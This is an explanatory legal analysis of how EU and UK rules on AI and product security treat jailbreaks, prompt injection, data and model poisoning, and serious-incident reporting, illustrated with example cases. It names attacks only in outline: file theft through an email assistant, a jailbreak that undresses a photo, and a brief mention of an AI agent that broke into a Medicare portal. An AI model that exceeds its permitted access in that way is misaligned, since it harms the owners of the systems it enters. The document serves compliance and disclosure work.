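When a vendor rules a jailbreak out of scope or declines to give a flaw a CVE number, it is usually applying its own policy. *Get Ready*, a law firm's briefing (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), observes that voluntary sharing has shaped vulnerability disclosure more than law has. Two European Union laws are changing this. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Britain has a voluntary code on AI security.

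### Attacks and errors in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to "high-risk" systems, so it does not cover an ordinary email assistant. High-risk systems include AI that ranks job applicants, assesses people's credit or recognises faces at a distance, and AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, deals separately with errors and attacks. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether or not anyone meant to cause them. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists five AI-specific problems that providers must address where appropriate:

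- data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The Act therefore settles one technical dispute, at least for high-risk systems, by treating adversarial examples as a security matter. It doesn't name prompt injection or jailbreaks. Prompt injection probably fits, because the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake". Jailbreaks are less certain to fit, because paragraph 5 concerns "unauthorised third parties" and the user normally has permission to use the system. The Act doesn't define "model flaws", so the term could cover either, or almost anything else.

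Paragraph 4 of Article 15 applies to providers even if nobody attacked their system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise concludes that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules both require resilience against disruptions to performance. But Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate. It requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which resembles the model card in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure.

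None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and remote face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

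Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as a significant change. If it does, a provider who retrains an old model to resist a new attack would take on all the duties at once, which is a reason not to retrain it.

### A ban that reaches some jailbreaks

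The 2026 regulation also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026. It covers some jailbreaks and isn't limited to high-risk systems.

The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as other systems if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct observed or reported misuse. In the recitals, which explain the regulation's aims, lawmakers mention refusal training and output filters, and count getting around such measures as foreseeable misuse.

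If somebody reports a prompt that makes a general image generator undress a photograph of a real woman, the provider can't simply close the report as expected behaviour. But the recitals allow safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so a low failure rate may be acceptable. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak that works three times in a hundred produces a "reproducible" outcome.

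### Serious incidents need harm, not an attacker

The AI Act's incident reporting rules start from the damage. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
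- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition doesn't mention an attacker or a vulnerability. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. It also lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity as a reportable breach of rights. The biased hiring model could therefore cause a serious incident, even though it meets neither half of the CVE definition. The draft covers only significant interference with rights on a large scale, so unfairly excluding one applicant wouldn't be enough.

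According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for an incident involving critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people across several countries. The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. The draft guidance counts software updates and configuration changes as possible alterations. A security team that wants to patch immediately may therefore have to notify the authorities first, but this is reasonable because retraining could destroy evidence.

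The focus on harm also excludes vulnerabilities that have not yet hurt anyone. If a researcher shows that a hospital's AI can misread a doctored scan, that finding is not a serious incident, and Article 73 would require a report only after a patient was harmed.

Article 73 was not among the postponed provisions, but it has no practical effect yet. The Commission explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides on the proposed delay, that no system counts as high-risk until the Act's classification rules apply, so nobody has to report under the article before then. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance on Article 73 as a draft after the 2026 changes.

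### The most capable general-purpose models

The EU AI Act already imposes a reporting duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55, these providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the 2026 regulation did not delay them.

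The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. A voluntary code of practice helps fill that gap. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, a provider reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report has to include a root cause analysis, which is difficult when the cause lies in a model's weights, since such causes are hard to name even in the vulnerability catalogues. Sending a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

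The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal would be a difficult case even if the portal had been European. The agent apparently reached no patients' records, so none of the four kinds of harm clearly applies.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and models inside products

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without its owner's permission.

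According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to national incident response teams and, normally, to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

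According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, and a customer complaint or a news report can start the time limit for reporting. A company whose customers still run an old version of its AI product therefore can't ignore an attack on that version just because a newer one resists it.

A model that comes as part of a product is very probably covered, because the definition concerns flaws of the product and doesn't require the flaw to be in ordinary code. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, if its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. It must still meet the separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

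The Act covers remote processing, such as a model running on a server, if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or took responsibility for its design. A phone app that depends on its maker's own model probably meets that test. A chatbot that people use only through a website may fall outside the Act, and it is unclear whether the Act covers the remote processing when an app sends questions to another company's model.

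Jailbreaks fit the reporting duty poorly. Someone who jailbreaks a downloaded model on their own computer owns the system, so they don't need anyone else's permission. A malicious user who defeats the safeguards on a vendor's servers might meet the literal definition, but that is weak grounds for concluding that every successful jailbreak must be reported within 24 hours.

### Britain's voluntary code

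The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code's 13 principles run from designing a system to disposing of its data and models. The code cites data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as part of the reason AI needs its own guidance, so it treats both as security problems regardless of whether they meet the CVE definition.

Some of the code's provisions would help with the difficulties vendors face. Under the code, developers should publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and test a major update as if it were a new model. System operators should monitor logs for unexpected behaviour as well as for security breaches. Many of these provisions use "shall", but they bind only organisations that choose to follow the code.

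ETSI, a European standards body, used the code as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later for a European Standard, EN 304 223. Both are voluntary too, although a customer can make compliance a condition of a contract. Neither the code nor the standard requires a company to report a dangerous hallucination to a regulator.

### Three cases

The interpretations below are based on the legal texts, not on court decisions. In two of the cases, the duty depends on the product, so those cases need to be split.

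| Case | Duty in force now | Duty still to come | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wanted man fools a police face-recognition camera | Cyber Resilience Act report | Article 15, December 2027 | Whether one missed match reveals a vulnerability |
| A thief unlocks a phone with a fake face | Cyber Resilience Act report | That Act's full security rules, December 2027 | Whether one false match reveals a vulnerability |
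| A stranger steals files through an email assistant | Cyber Resilience Act report | That Act's full security rules, December 2027 | Whether a hosted model is part of the product |
| A medical device recommends a dose that injures a patient | Report under medical device law | Article 15, August 2028, if the device is high-risk | Whether the advice caused the injury |
| A general chatbot gives fatal medical advice | Article 55 report, if its model has systemic risk | None specific to this case | Whether the advice caused the death |

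**Face recognition.** Under the AI Act, the camera is high-risk because it recognises people at a distance. The phone's login is not, provided its only purpose is to check that a person is who he claims to be. Article 15 therefore doesn't protect the login, although a stranger who defeats it gets into someone else's data. The Cyber Resilience Act could cover both products, but it has no equivalent of the CVE rule on imperfect detection, so a manufacturer must judge whether a failure is an ordinary error or an exploitable weakness. A fake face that works on demand is much stronger evidence of a weakness than a single mistaken match. If the camera misses the wanted man and he goes on to hurt somebody, Article 73 of the AI Act might eventually apply too, but only if the harm would not have happened without the missed match.

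Prompt injection against the email assistant is the clearest case. A malicious outsider has used a flaw in a product to take files without the owner's permission, and the manufacturer's duty to report exploitation doesn't depend on a CVE number or on its bug bounty rules. If the files contain personal data, the company that lost them may also have to report a breach under data protection law. EchoLeak would probably not have triggered the manufacturer's duty, because researchers found it and Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

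Prompt injection has no complete fix, but under the Act a "mitigating measure" is enough to start the 14-day period for the final report. Closing the route by which the files left would probably count, even if the model still follows strangers' instructions.

If an AI medical device hallucinates a wrong dose, the error would normally be reported only to the medical device authorities. Medical device law has its own reporting system, which counts any malfunction or deterioration in performance as an incident. The AI Act avoids a second report by limiting the reporting duty in Article 73, for medical devices, to breaches of fundamental rights. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, and a hallucination without a malicious actor wouldn't be an actively exploited vulnerability anyway.

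A general chatbot usually falls outside medical device law because its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment. A vendor can strengthen that position by telling users not to rely on it for medical advice, as OLMo's developers did for legal advice in their model card. That disclaimer wouldn't by itself remove a duty under Article 55, which covers the model regardless of the chatbot's stated purpose. But the provider would first have to learn of the death and then judge whether the person would have lived without the chatbot's answer.
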